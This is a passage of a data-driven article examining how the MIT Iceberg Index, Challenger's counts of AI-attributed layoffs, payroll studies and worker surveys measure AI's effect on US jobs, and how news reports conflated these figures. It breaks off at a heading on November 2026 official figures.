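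The consultancy Oxford Economics estimates that 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs every month, or 18 million to nearly 22 million a year. Challenger's 1.2 million announced cuts in 2025 were about 6% of that, so the 4.5% attributed to AI is a share of a small and untypical part of all job losses. It would be wrong to apply that percentage to the rest, because the restaurants, builders and small shops that make up much of the economy have little in common with a large technology company.

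Employers that do announce cuts don't have to mention AI. A chief executive may mention it to impress investors, or leave it out for fear of how staff, unions or politicians will react. "Restructuring" and "cost-cutting" are vague enough to cover almost anything. Employers cited one or the other for 215,003 cuts in 2025, nearly four times the AI total, and gave no reason for another 21,918.

The technological update category is the easiest of these gaps to measure. Challenger labelled it "possibly AI" in 2025 and put 20,219 cuts in it. The economics blog Econbrowser (2026) made a deliberately high estimate by adding all of them to the AI total, which raised AI's share of the year's cuts from 4.5% to 6.2%. Through September, this category was larger than the AI category. Challenger then added nothing to it for the rest of the year, while the AI total tripled. Employers may have started to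 say "AI" where they used to say "automation" or "new systems", or Challenger may have started to classify such statements differently.

There is no good way to tell whether these errors make the count too high or too low overall. AI washing accounts for an unknown share of the 54,836 cuts, but the count also misses small layoffs and cuts that employers don't publicly attribute to AI. The number of missed jobs is also unknown and could in principle be much larger.

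### The claim of more than 100,000 losses

The Iceberg paper's unsourced figure of more than 100,000 AI-linked job losses in 2025 does not come from this count. The paper's first version is dated 16 October 2025, when Challenger's latest AI total was 17,375. Adding every cut in the technological update category would have raised that total to only 37,594.

A different Challenger figure does match. Technology companies had announced about 108,000 cuts by the end of September, for all reasons. The paper's October version also referred to "tech layoffs" in its summary of the results, so the team may have treated every layoff in the technology industry as a result of AI. If this guess is right, the claim includes people who lost their jobs because of over-hiring, mergers or weak sales. The claim should not be used as a second estimate of AI-related job losses alongside Challenger's.

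### The count in 2026

Employers have cited AI far more often in 2026, although they have announced fewer cuts overall. Blumenfeld reported in the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) on 3 December that employers had announced 692,510 cuts through November, down 41% from 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025. Two press summaries of that release, CEO Magazyn Polska's *Zwolnienia związane z AI. W USA zapowiedziano 75 tys. cięć* (2026) and 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), give 142,393 as the number of cuts attributed to AI so far this year, or 21% of the total. 中财网, a Chinese financial news site, also reports that 20,992 of these came in November and that the count since 2023 has reached 214,218. That count equals this year's figure plus the 71,825 in Challenger's earlier reports for 2023 to 2025.

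The table shows that the cuts fell unevenly over the year. The figures for February and March, for July, and for August to October come from subtracting one running total from another.

| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February and March | 20,021 | 108,927 | 18% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
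| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

May had the highest monthly total of job cuts attributed to AI since tracking began, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026). By October the monthly figure had fallen below 1,320, about 3% of that month's cuts, and in November it rose more than sixteenfold. These swings reflect when a few large employers announced cuts, not changes in AI's capability, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of the trend.

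AI's share of job cuts rose from 4.7% through November 2025 to 20.6% a year later, which is too large a rise to dismiss in the same way. Part of the increase came from cuts for other reasons falling by half, from 1,116,127 to 550,117. If employers had cited AI for as many cuts as in 2025, its share would still have roughly doubled, to 9.0%. The rest of the rise came from additional cuts attributed to AI.

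Much of the fall in other cuts came from government, where the total dropped from about 308,000 to 23,794 after the DOGE cuts ended. Outside government, announced cuts fell by 22%, so the rising AI share does not mean that layoffs overall are increasing. Employers' hiring plans were also up 36% on the year before.

A change of labels may account for some of the 160% rise in AI-attributed cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026) describes the technological update category as "automation" instead of the earlier "possibly AI", and lists only 1,353 cuts in it for the first half of the year. Combining it with the AI category in both years reduces the increase to about 92%, or slightly more if the firm has added to the smaller category since June. The AI category could also include cuts that employers would once have called restructuring. Even so, the combined count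 nearly doubled, so it seems likely that more employers really are planning their workforces around AI.

The employers citing AI have changed as well. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts of any kind in November, so at least 14,043 of the month's AI-attributed cuts, or two thirds, came from other industries. Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI and tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. The Iceberg study gives reason to expect exposed work in office industries such as insurance, but an employer's announcement does not show that AI can do that work.

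Procter & Gamble's announcement is hard to convert into a monthly count of job cuts. The company said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 attributes the reduction to automation. Challenger has to turn that range into one number and assign it to a single month, although some of the jobs may last another four years. Most product-supply jobs at such a company are presumably in factories and warehouses, where much of the automation is physical. The Iceberg Index excludes physical automation, so if Challenger counted these cuts under AI, many of them are for work that the 11.7% does not cover.

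## How news reports joined the study to the layoff count

Reporters began printing the 11.7% figure beside Challenger's layoff count in December 2025. The MIT study had been in the news for less than four weeks, but many outlets had already switched from calling its result a share of wages to calling it the share of workers or jobs that AI could replace. This made the two figures look like the same kind of number.

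### From performing skills to replacing workers

Chopra and colleagues write in their abstract that the index measures the wage value of skills AI can perform, "not displacement outcomes or adoption timelines". CNBC covered the study on 26 November 2025 and wrote that AI "can already replace" 11.7% of the US workforce. That wording changes a share of wages into a share of workers. It also implies that AI can replace the people whose skills it can perform, which is not necessarily true.

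Most of the early reports made at least one of these changes. Smith's article in Fortune appeared the next morning, and its headline also referred to AI replacing nearly 12% of the workforce. TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* said that AI could replace 11.7% of workers, but added that this was "not to say they will be". Gizmodo was sceptical of the study but still described AI as capable of replacing 11.7% of US labour. It raised the good objection that people constantly work outside their job descriptions and deal with unusual cases. O*NET's profiles of typical workers are unlikely to capture much of that.

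The property news site GlobeSt went furthest. Its article *MIT Finds Hidden Wave of AI Job Losses* (2025), published on 3 December, begins by stating that AI could displace more than one in ten US jobs. It then describes the Surface Index as capturing "only 2.2% of current job displacement", but the study did not measure current displacement. The article goes on to consider how the losses would affect property through less spending in shops, fewer new households renting flats and less demand for offices. The study does not estimate job losses, so it cannot support these predictions, though mass job losses might well have such effects.

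PYMNTS ran the same kind of headline, *MIT Says AI Could Replace Nearly 12% of US Workforce*, but its article was much more careful. PYMNTS explained that the index measures exposure, not adoption or displacement, and includes tasks AI could do "even if no employer has automated them yet". It expected many exposed jobs to become a mixture of human and AI work. It was less careful about the unit, describing the exposed tasks as equal to 11.7% of the workforce.

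Careful accounts of both points also appeared, some of them much later. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (July 2026) gives the 11.7% as a share of the national wage bill. It also states that AI has not taken $1.2 trillion from workers and that 11.7% of jobs are not about to disappear.

Chopra and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion. Near the start of their section on the 2.2% figure, they claim, without citing a source, that more than 100,000 job losses were linked to AI. A reporter who read the two figures together could easily conclude that the Surface Index tracks layoffs, which is how GlobeSt described it.

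### The claim that AI is already cheap enough

Smith added a claim about cost that is not in the study, writing in Fortune that AI is now "advanced and cheap enough" to do work equal to nearly 12% of US jobs. Smith contrasted the study with earlier estimates of theoretical exposure and wrote that the study focuses on jobs where AI costs the same as human labour or less.

The index is itself a measure of exposure and leaves out what the tools cost to run, so both parts of that description are wrong.

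Smith may have mistaken the weighting by wages for a test of whether AI would be worth buying. The error may also have come from a mix-up with earlier work from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Smith's article mentions later. Those researchers did consider cost, and they found that fully replacing people in many roles was still too expensive or impractical, even where the technology could do the tasks. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for an initial draft and that an editor had verified the article, but this does not show whether a person or the software introduced the error.

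The mistake makes the 55,000 job cuts attributed to AI look like the start of much larger cuts. If AI could already do 11.7% of the country's work for less than people charge, employers would have a strong reason to cut jobs soon.

### The December reports

Around 21 December 2025, CNBC published a list of companies that had cited AI for layoffs, and reported the MIT study alongside Challenger's layoff count. Other outlets repeated the combination, including the news site Catenaa on the same day, in *US Job Market Saw 55,000 Layoffs Related To AI In 2025* (Ranasinghe, 2025). TelecomLive and Communicate (2025) credited CNBC for the layoff count. All three present the material in much the same order: the number of cuts, the pressure on companies from rising costs, and then the study.

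In these articles, the study helps explain why AI appeals to employers. Ranasinghe described AI as "an attractive, short-term solution" for firms facing inflation and tariffs, and added in the next sentence that it can do the job of 11.7% of the labour market and save as much as $1.2 trillion in wages. Ranasinghe argued that companies are cutting jobs to save money, and that MIT has measured how much they could save. Ranasinghe did not present the 55,000 cuts as the first part of the 11.7%, though a reader could take them that way.

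Ranasinghe also wrote that AI "was responsible for" the 55,000 cuts, which is stronger than saying that employers cited it. The article ends with Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, who told CNBC that many companies had overhired during the pandemic and might now be using AI as a scapegoat.

### The January reports

Much of the January coverage used the layoff count without the study. On 20 January 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, managing director of the International Monetary Fund, told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI was hitting the labour market "like a tsunami" (Bhaimiya, 2026, *AI impacting labor market 'like a tsunami' as layoff fears mount*). The version of Bhaimiya's article on Recruiting News Network describes AI as a significant factor in nearly 55,000 layoffs but does not mention the 11.7% figure. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) and LatestLY's *Layoffs Due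 to AI* (2026) cover the same remarks and also omit the figure.

These three reports cited the layoff count alongside a Stanford study of employment among recent graduates. That study matches the count more closely than the Iceberg Index does, because it looked at jobs rather than at what software can do. eWeek and LatestLY also reported a warning from Deutsche Bank analysts that companies would engage in "AI redundancy washing" in 2026.

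Digital Journal's *AI and automation cut 54,836 U.S. jobs in 2025* is the clearest January example of the pairing. The article has no date, but Challenger first published that total on 8 January 2026, and the article describes 2026 as still "shaping up". It cites The Guardian for the claim that Amazon and other large companies cut thousands of roles because of AI.

Digital Journal used the study to support a different point from the December reports. It says layoffs are accelerating and 2026 could be one of the worst years for job losses in decades, then introduces the study with "For example". But a finding about what AI tools can do is not an example of layoffs speeding up. The sentence about the study is almost identical to Ranasinghe's, so both writers probably took it from the same source without checking the paper.

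The rest of the article depends on an analysis by a law firm, J&Y Law, and several of its figures do not support the claims attached to them:

- It offers July's 62,075 job cuts as evidence that layoffs tied to AI were accelerating into late 2025. That is more than the AI total for the entire year, so it must include cuts for other reasons. AI-attributed cuts in fact fell from 31,039 in October to 142 in December.
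- It lists automation among the main drivers of 308,167 government job cuts. Challenger attributed 293,753 of the year's cuts to DOGE.
- It reports that employers created only 86,132 jobs through July while they laid off 1.6 million people a month. At those rates the country would have lost about 11 million jobs in seven months. The smaller number is probably a count of announced hiring plans, which cover a small part of all hiring.

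Each of these errors makes AI look more destructive or the job market look worse. The 11.7% figure fits easily into such an article because a reader who has just read that AI is eliminating jobs faster than the market can adjust has little reason to ask whether the study was about jobs.

### What it would take to save $1.2 trillion

Ranasinghe and Digital Journal both wrote that AI could save as much as $1.2 trillion in wages, and TelecomLive wrote that it could save companies this amount. TechRadar called the same sum a loss of wages. Employers still pay the $1.2 trillion each year for work that includes the exposed skills, so they have not saved it and workers have not lost it.

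To save all of it, employers would have to use the tools wherever the study finds exposure and reduce their payrolls by the full value of the exposed skills. They would also have to pay nothing for software, mistakes or supervision. Ten clerks who earn $50,000 each and have a fifth of their pay exposed account for $100,000 of the national figure. What their employer saves could vary a great deal:

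| What the employer does | Cut in payroll | Cost of the tool | Net saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dismisses two clerks, with a free tool that makes no mistakes | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Dismisses one clerk, because the others must check the tool's work | $50,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Dismisses nobody and takes on more work | $0 | $15,000 | −$15,000 |

In the last case, the employer may still benefit financially if the extra work brings in enough money, but the gain would come from sales rather than lower wages. The saving could also be larger than the table suggests, since an employer that dismisses a clerk stops paying for benefits such as health insurance, which the study's wage figures leave out. Chopra and colleagues did not estimate any of these amounts. "Up to $1.2 trillion" is therefore misleading when it is read as a cautious upper limit on savings, which the calculation did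 not measure.

### Dividing the layoffs by the exposed work

Someone who reads the two figures as one story will probably want to know how much of the job loss has already happened. If 11.7% is a share of workers, it represents 17.7 million of the 151 million in the study, and the 54,836 cuts are 0.3% of that. This ratio is not evidence that 99.7% of the job losses are still to come, or that AI has hardly any effect on jobs.

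The exposed pay is spread over parts of many more than 17.7 million jobs, so no group of 17.7 million replaceable people exists. But comparing wages instead of people does not change the ratio much. If the people in the announced cuts earned $100,000 each, their pay would total $5.5 billion, or about 0.5% of $1.2 trillion.

Time is a bigger problem. The index estimates what AI tools could do at one point in 2025, while the layoff count adds up announcements over a year. Employers do not start again from zero each January, so there is no particular reason to choose one year over three. The answer depends heavily on the choice:

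| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of 17.7 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 0.3% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 71,825 | 0.4% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 0.8% |
| 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 | 1.2% |

The last share is about four times the first. The 17.7 million also stays the same in every row, although AI has improved a lot since the team compiled its catalogue of tools.

The ratio also divides a count based on employers' statements by a research team's estimate, and the announced cuts need not involve exposed work. Some of the jobs may go to robots, which the Iceberg Index excludes. A percentage like this makes sense only if the smaller number is part of the larger one, and some of the announced cuts may fall outside the estimate.

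### What the gap between them can show

There is still a reasonable case for printing both figures. Readers may expect imminent mass layoffs if they see only the 11.7%, or think AI can't do much yet if they see only the 54,836. AI's capability and employers' stated use of it both matter to how AI affects work, and together the figures suggest that employers are announcing far fewer cuts than the exposed work would allow.

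That conclusion holds even if the layoff count is far off. If Challenger missed nine out of every ten jobs cut because of AI in 2025, the true number would be about 548,000, which is still only 3% of 17.7 million. The two figures together are therefore useful evidence against the idea that employers cut jobs as soon as a suitable tool exists.

The gap between the two totals is much weaker evidence about the future, because it has several possible causes. Employers may be slow to adopt tools that work well, in which case more displacement could follow. The tools may be too expensive or make too many mistakes. Firms may use them and keep their staff, or may quietly stop hiring. The 11.7% may also be too high. Nobody can tell from the two totals which of these causes matters most.

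A comparison by occupation would be more informative. Bhaimiya reported that Salesforce let 4,000 customer support workers go and that its chief executive said AI was already doing half of the work at the company. A high index score for customer support would make his explanation somewhat more believable, and a low score would be a reason to question the explanation or the index. The same check across many employers would show whether the cuts attributed to AI are concentrated in work that scores high on the index. It would require the occupations of the people laid off, which a national total does not include.

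In a Fortune article of 2 February 2026, Rogelberg used both figures but reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Digital Journal, which had treated the layoff count as evidence that AI was destroying jobs quickly. Rogelberg cited the MIT study as one of the findings that some people had taken as a sign of massive disruption, then gave reasons for doubt, including research by the Yale Budget Lab. Rogelberg also used the 55,000 cuts attributed to AI as evidence that AI explained few of the layoffs, since they were a small share of all announced cuts and employers blamed 245,000 on market and economic conditions.

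Rogelberg's account is the more accurate of the two, but it wrongly treats the MIT figure as a forecast. It groups the figure with a Goldman Sachs estimate that 6% to 7% of US workers could lose their jobs if AI came into wide use, and says "those forecasts" do not reflect today's situation. Only the Goldman Sachs estimate is a forecast, and it is a conditional one. A low number of layoffs therefore does not prove the 11.7% wrong. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, made this distinction in the same article, saying that people do not all lose their jobs the day after a technology becomes able to do something, but that they might still lose them in five years.

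### Several studies called "the MIT study"

MIT researchers have published work on AI and jobs that supports different conclusions. Smith's article alone refers to three pieces of MIT research. The "rising tide" study, which tested AI on written tasks, also comes from MIT, and in April 2026 Axios presented it as a challenge to predictions of a jobs apocalypse. Someone who remembers only that "an MIT study" found something about AI and work could easily confuse one study's findings with another's.

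The Iceberg study is most likely to be confused with *State of AI in Business*, a 2025 report famous for its 95% figure. Gizmodo's *AI Gets the Blame for 55,000 Layoffs in 2025* (2025) cites this report, not the Iceberg study, alongside Challenger's count. According to Gizmodo, 95% of organisations that launched AI initiatives saw no financial return. The article uses this to suggest that AI is a convenient excuse for layoffs, since it is hard to see how a technology that earns nothing could replace so many people.

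A report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a member of the US House of Representatives, also uses the 95% figure alongside Challenger's figures for October, but as the share of AI pilots that never got past the testing phase. This is different from the share of companies that got no financial return, because a company could abandon nine of its ten pilots and still make a large profit from the tenth.

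The two MIT figures, 95% and 11.7%, can both be right. A tool may be able to post invoices even if a firm fails to connect it to its accounts or persuade its staff to trust it. But the figure a news report chooses largely decides what Challenger's count of 55,000 cuts appears to mean. The cuts look like the result of a powerful technology if the report cites the 11.7%, while AI looks like an excuse for them if it cites the 95%.

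Gizmodo also got the arithmetic wrong. It gave the total as 1.1 million and then called 55,000 "less than 1% of all job losses", but 55,000 is 5% of 1.1 million. The "less than 1%" figure would be correct only as a share of all US layoffs, including unannounced ones.

### TechEquity's review of widely cited research

The advocacy group TechEquity has examined the research behind headlines of this kind. For TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026), the group reviewed 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most often. It sorted them by conclusion, and it summarises the results on a website, TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*:

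| Conclusion | Studies |
|---|---:|
| AI is causing, or will cause, significant job displacement | 13 |
| It is unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs | 13 |
| New jobs and opportunities will offset any displacement | 2 |

These numbers show what journalists like to cite, which may differ from what most researchers find. The top row also combines studies of past job losses with predictions of future ones, and the two need quite different evidence. TechEquity reports that the more cautious studies tend to use a wider range of data and better methods, but are less likely to appear in headlines.

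TechEquity's account of its findings does not identify the Iceberg study as one of the 28, so the review can't be cited as a judgment of it. The study would also be hard to classify. Chopra and colleagues say they do not measure displacement, which would place it with the studies that leave displacement uncertain, but the headlines would place it with the 13 that find significant displacement.

Some of TechEquity's criticisms apply to the study either way. More than half of the 13 studies in the top row used an AI model to decide which tasks AI could do, and TechEquity doubts that such models can judge this for complicated workplaces. Chopra and colleagues also used a language model, to match tools to skills, although people reviewed the results. TechEquity also objects to treating a job as a list of separate tasks, when one task often depends on another. The Iceberg Index has the same weakness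 because it adds up skills one at a time.

Other criticisms apply more to the news coverage than to the paper. TechEquity criticizes studies that count every worker with exposed tasks as at risk and assume employers will replace a worker once AI can do the work. Chopra and colleagues do neither, but CNBC, GlobeSt and Digital Journal added the assumption about employers when they wrote that AI could replace, displace or do the job of 11.7% of the workforce.

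## What employment records and worker surveys show

Unlike the Iceberg Index and the layoff count, payroll records and government surveys can show whether people in exposed occupations have fared worse than others. Overall, their unemployment has risen no faster than that of workers with little exposure. But employment of people in their early twenties in exposed occupations has fallen since late 2022, mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

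### The Stanford payroll study

Much of the evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed millions of these employees month by month up to September 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

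The team ranked occupations using GPT-4's ratings of O*NET tasks, then divided the occupations into five groups. This measure differs from the Iceberg Index, so the results are not a test of the MIT team's scores.

Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. The 16% figure is a relative decline, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. It is larger because it is relative to young workers in less exposed jobs, whose numbers grew, and because it adjusts for changes at individual firms.

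Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switched to a simpler headline measure when they updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records up to June 2026. They report that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. In the other three groups, every 100 had become 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from employment growth in the less exposed groups.

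The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% on the new measure. The earlier figure of 16% came from a different method and is not comparable. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The team concludes that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

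A slump at firms that employ many young programmers could produce the same pattern without AI. The original 16% estimate controls for this by comparing young workers at the same firm in the same month, an adjustment economists call a firm-time fixed effect.

Suppose an insurer loses customers and cuts its young staff in less exposed jobs from 50 to 45, a fall of 10%. In the model, that 10% counts as the effect of the insurer's troubles, and the same fall would take its young staff in exposed jobs from 100 to 90. If only 76 remain, the shortfall of 14 is a relative decline of about 16%. The published estimate is in effect an average of such gaps over many firms.

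This removes anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally, but not a change that affects the firm's exposed jobs more than its other jobs. For example, the insurer might cancel its software projects because borrowing has become expensive, but keep its post room fully staffed.

The estimates that use this adjustment have become weaker. For the 2026 version, the team improved how it matches ADP's job codes to the exposure ratings and filled in many missing codes. When it repeated the calculation with the rules for selecting firms from its first version, published in August 2025, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to 5%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The decline in the next fifth grew from about 10% to 12%. With looser rules for selecting firms, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant.

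Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the 19% because it requires no modelling choices. That is an advantage, but the 19% also reflects any problems at individual firms, which the older method was meant to remove.

### Other explanations for the decline

The team tested other explanations by controlling for other characteristics of each occupation. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are based on the study's standard errors.

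| What the comparison takes into account | Difference in growth (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Scope for remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

The objection about interest rates rests mainly on timing. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the rate increases began but before ChatGPT's release. AI models were also very limited in 2022.

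Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the estimate barely changes when they account for interest rates, and that the decline continued after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. But they concede that their measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software firms. SIEPR notes that when the team added controls to an earlier version, the decline became notable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms used it, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its beginning.

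The pandemic also distorts the comparison. Employment of young people in exposed occupations boomed relative to other jobs until mid-2020, so some decline was likely afterwards. The team calculates that the relative gap has fallen by about 30 points from that peak. Thirteen of those points reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the other 17 came later.

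Education is harder to separate from AI. Adjusting for college degrees halves the estimate, and the range then includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case education is part of how AI affects jobs and adjusting for it hides a real effect. The payroll data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it includes too few comparable jobs with many graduates and little exposure to AI. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

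Two teams applied the same method to different data and got opposite results about remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires mostly disappeared once they accounted for remote work. The Stanford team repeated this analysis on ADP's records and found that the link with AI remained, while the link with remote work disappeared. At least one of the data sets must be unrepresentative of junior hiring.

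There is some reason to doubt ADP's data, because its clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and have more staff in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment growth for young workers was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth in ADP's data, but only 2.2 points lower in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes to the Census Bureau's weights may explain part of the difference, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country. Some of the missing young workers may have found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample.

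These objections don't fully account for the decline, which persists when the team leaves out technology firms or computer occupations and is steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early, descriptive indicators and say they have not shown that AI caused the decline.

### The Yale Budget Lab and workers of all ages

Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab look for AI's effects in the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share in the occupations it affects should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's October 2025 report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found a broadly stable labour market.

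The lab reached a similar conclusion in its edition of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

This is compatible with the Stanford result, because the occupational mix includes workers of all ages. Suppose an exposed occupation has 1,000 workers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25. If the number of young workers falls by 11% to 89 and the number of older workers grows by 5% to 945, the occupation grows by 3.4% to 1,034 workers, even though it has become harder for young people to enter.

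The affected group is also too small to change national figures much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% equals roughly 1% of all jobs in the sample at most, and many of those people will have found other work or stayed in education. Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that the actual fall in employment among the most exposed young workers would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022, even if all of it had turned into unemployment.

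Other studies of the wider labour market have produced results similar to Yale's. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. Their estimates lean slightly towards fewer postings and more job losses, but are precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement.

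The Stanford result is harder to reconcile with *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), which uses data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu found the same result when they added people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.

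The two teams' results may differ partly because they measured different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but she is missing from the Stanford team's count of young programmers. The household survey also includes few young people in any one occupation, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they tried to repeat their analysis with it, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

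### Studies based on how people use AI

All the exposure ratings so far estimate what AI could do. Anthropic's data on Claude conversations show which tasks people use it for, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with these data. Anthropic separates conversations in which Claude does a task for the user from those in which it helps the user do the task. The first kind of use is more likely to replace labour.

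Occupations one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations vary) above the average in the first kind of use had about 10 points less employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The gap was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. The second kind of use had no significant relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Later data on Claude use, up to 2026, gave much the same results.

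Once the team accounted for these two kinds of use, an occupation's overall AI use did not significantly predict young people's employment. A measure that combines the two kinds could hide opposite effects, which may be one reason Yale found no connection between AI use and jobs.

These results measure AI use more directly than the exposure ratings do, but they cover only one company's models. They also include conversations with students and hobbyists, so a student who has Claude write a program adds to the figures for software developers, even though no employer has replaced anyone.

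*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, used the same company's data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth in occupations with high AI use fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford team, by contrast, found little difference in base pay by exposure to AI.

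Edlich and Slok attribute the result to firms keeping the gains from AI instead of passing them on to workers. However, the effect was largest among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and it was not significant among top earners. Hartley and colleagues found that about 20% of workers earning under $50,000 used generative AI at work, compared with nearly 50% of those earning over $200,000. If AI were holding down wages, one might expect the effect to appear first among the people who use AI most. Something else that affected low-paid work after 2023 may explain part of the result.

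It is also still early to look for large effects. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

### What workers report

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 US workers between 30 July and 4 August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, he reported in Fortune (2026). Dixon concludes that AI has not yet caused substantial job losses or gains for these workers.

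Three per cent of 1,250 is about 38 people. For a random sample of 1,250, the usual margin of error on that share is about one percentage point, so the true figure could be from 2% to 4%. Applied to all 151 million workers in the Iceberg study, that range would mean 3 million to 6 million people. The survey's central estimate of 4.5 million is about 25 times the 184,538 AI-attributed job cuts that Challenger recorded from 2023 to the end of July 2026.

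That is possible, since Challenger counts only announced cuts. Oxford Economics estimates that Americans lose 1.5 million to 1.8 million jobs a month. At that rate, they lost roughly 65 million to 77 million jobs over the period, and 4.5 million would be 6% or 7% of the total.

The survey's margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and other errors could be larger. When very few people have had an experience, a few mistaken answers change the result a lot. If 1% of the sample had lost a job to AI and another 2% clicked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, the result would still be 3%. Some respondents may have counted the loss of a client or a second job, or remembered a 2022 layoff as more recent than it was.

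A more basic problem is that workers often can't know why they lost a job. A bookkeeper may blame the new invoice software when the firm was short of money, or accept "restructuring" as the reason when the software had taken over the work. Employers know more but, as the suspicions of AI washing show, also have reasons to misreport it. Dixon's survey is useful because workers don't have to impress investors, but their accounts are less informed than their employers' would be.

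The survey also has gaps that would make its figure too low. Its respondents were workers, so it may have missed people who lost a job and never found another. It also can't count people who would have been hired without AI, because rejected applicants seldom know whether the employer chose someone else or used software instead.

Workers expect far more job losses than they report having experienced. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, the average worker put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. People who used AI at work put it at 25%, and their estimates rose with hours of use. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people judge the risk by what they see the software do rather than by layoffs around them.

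### The official figures for November 2026

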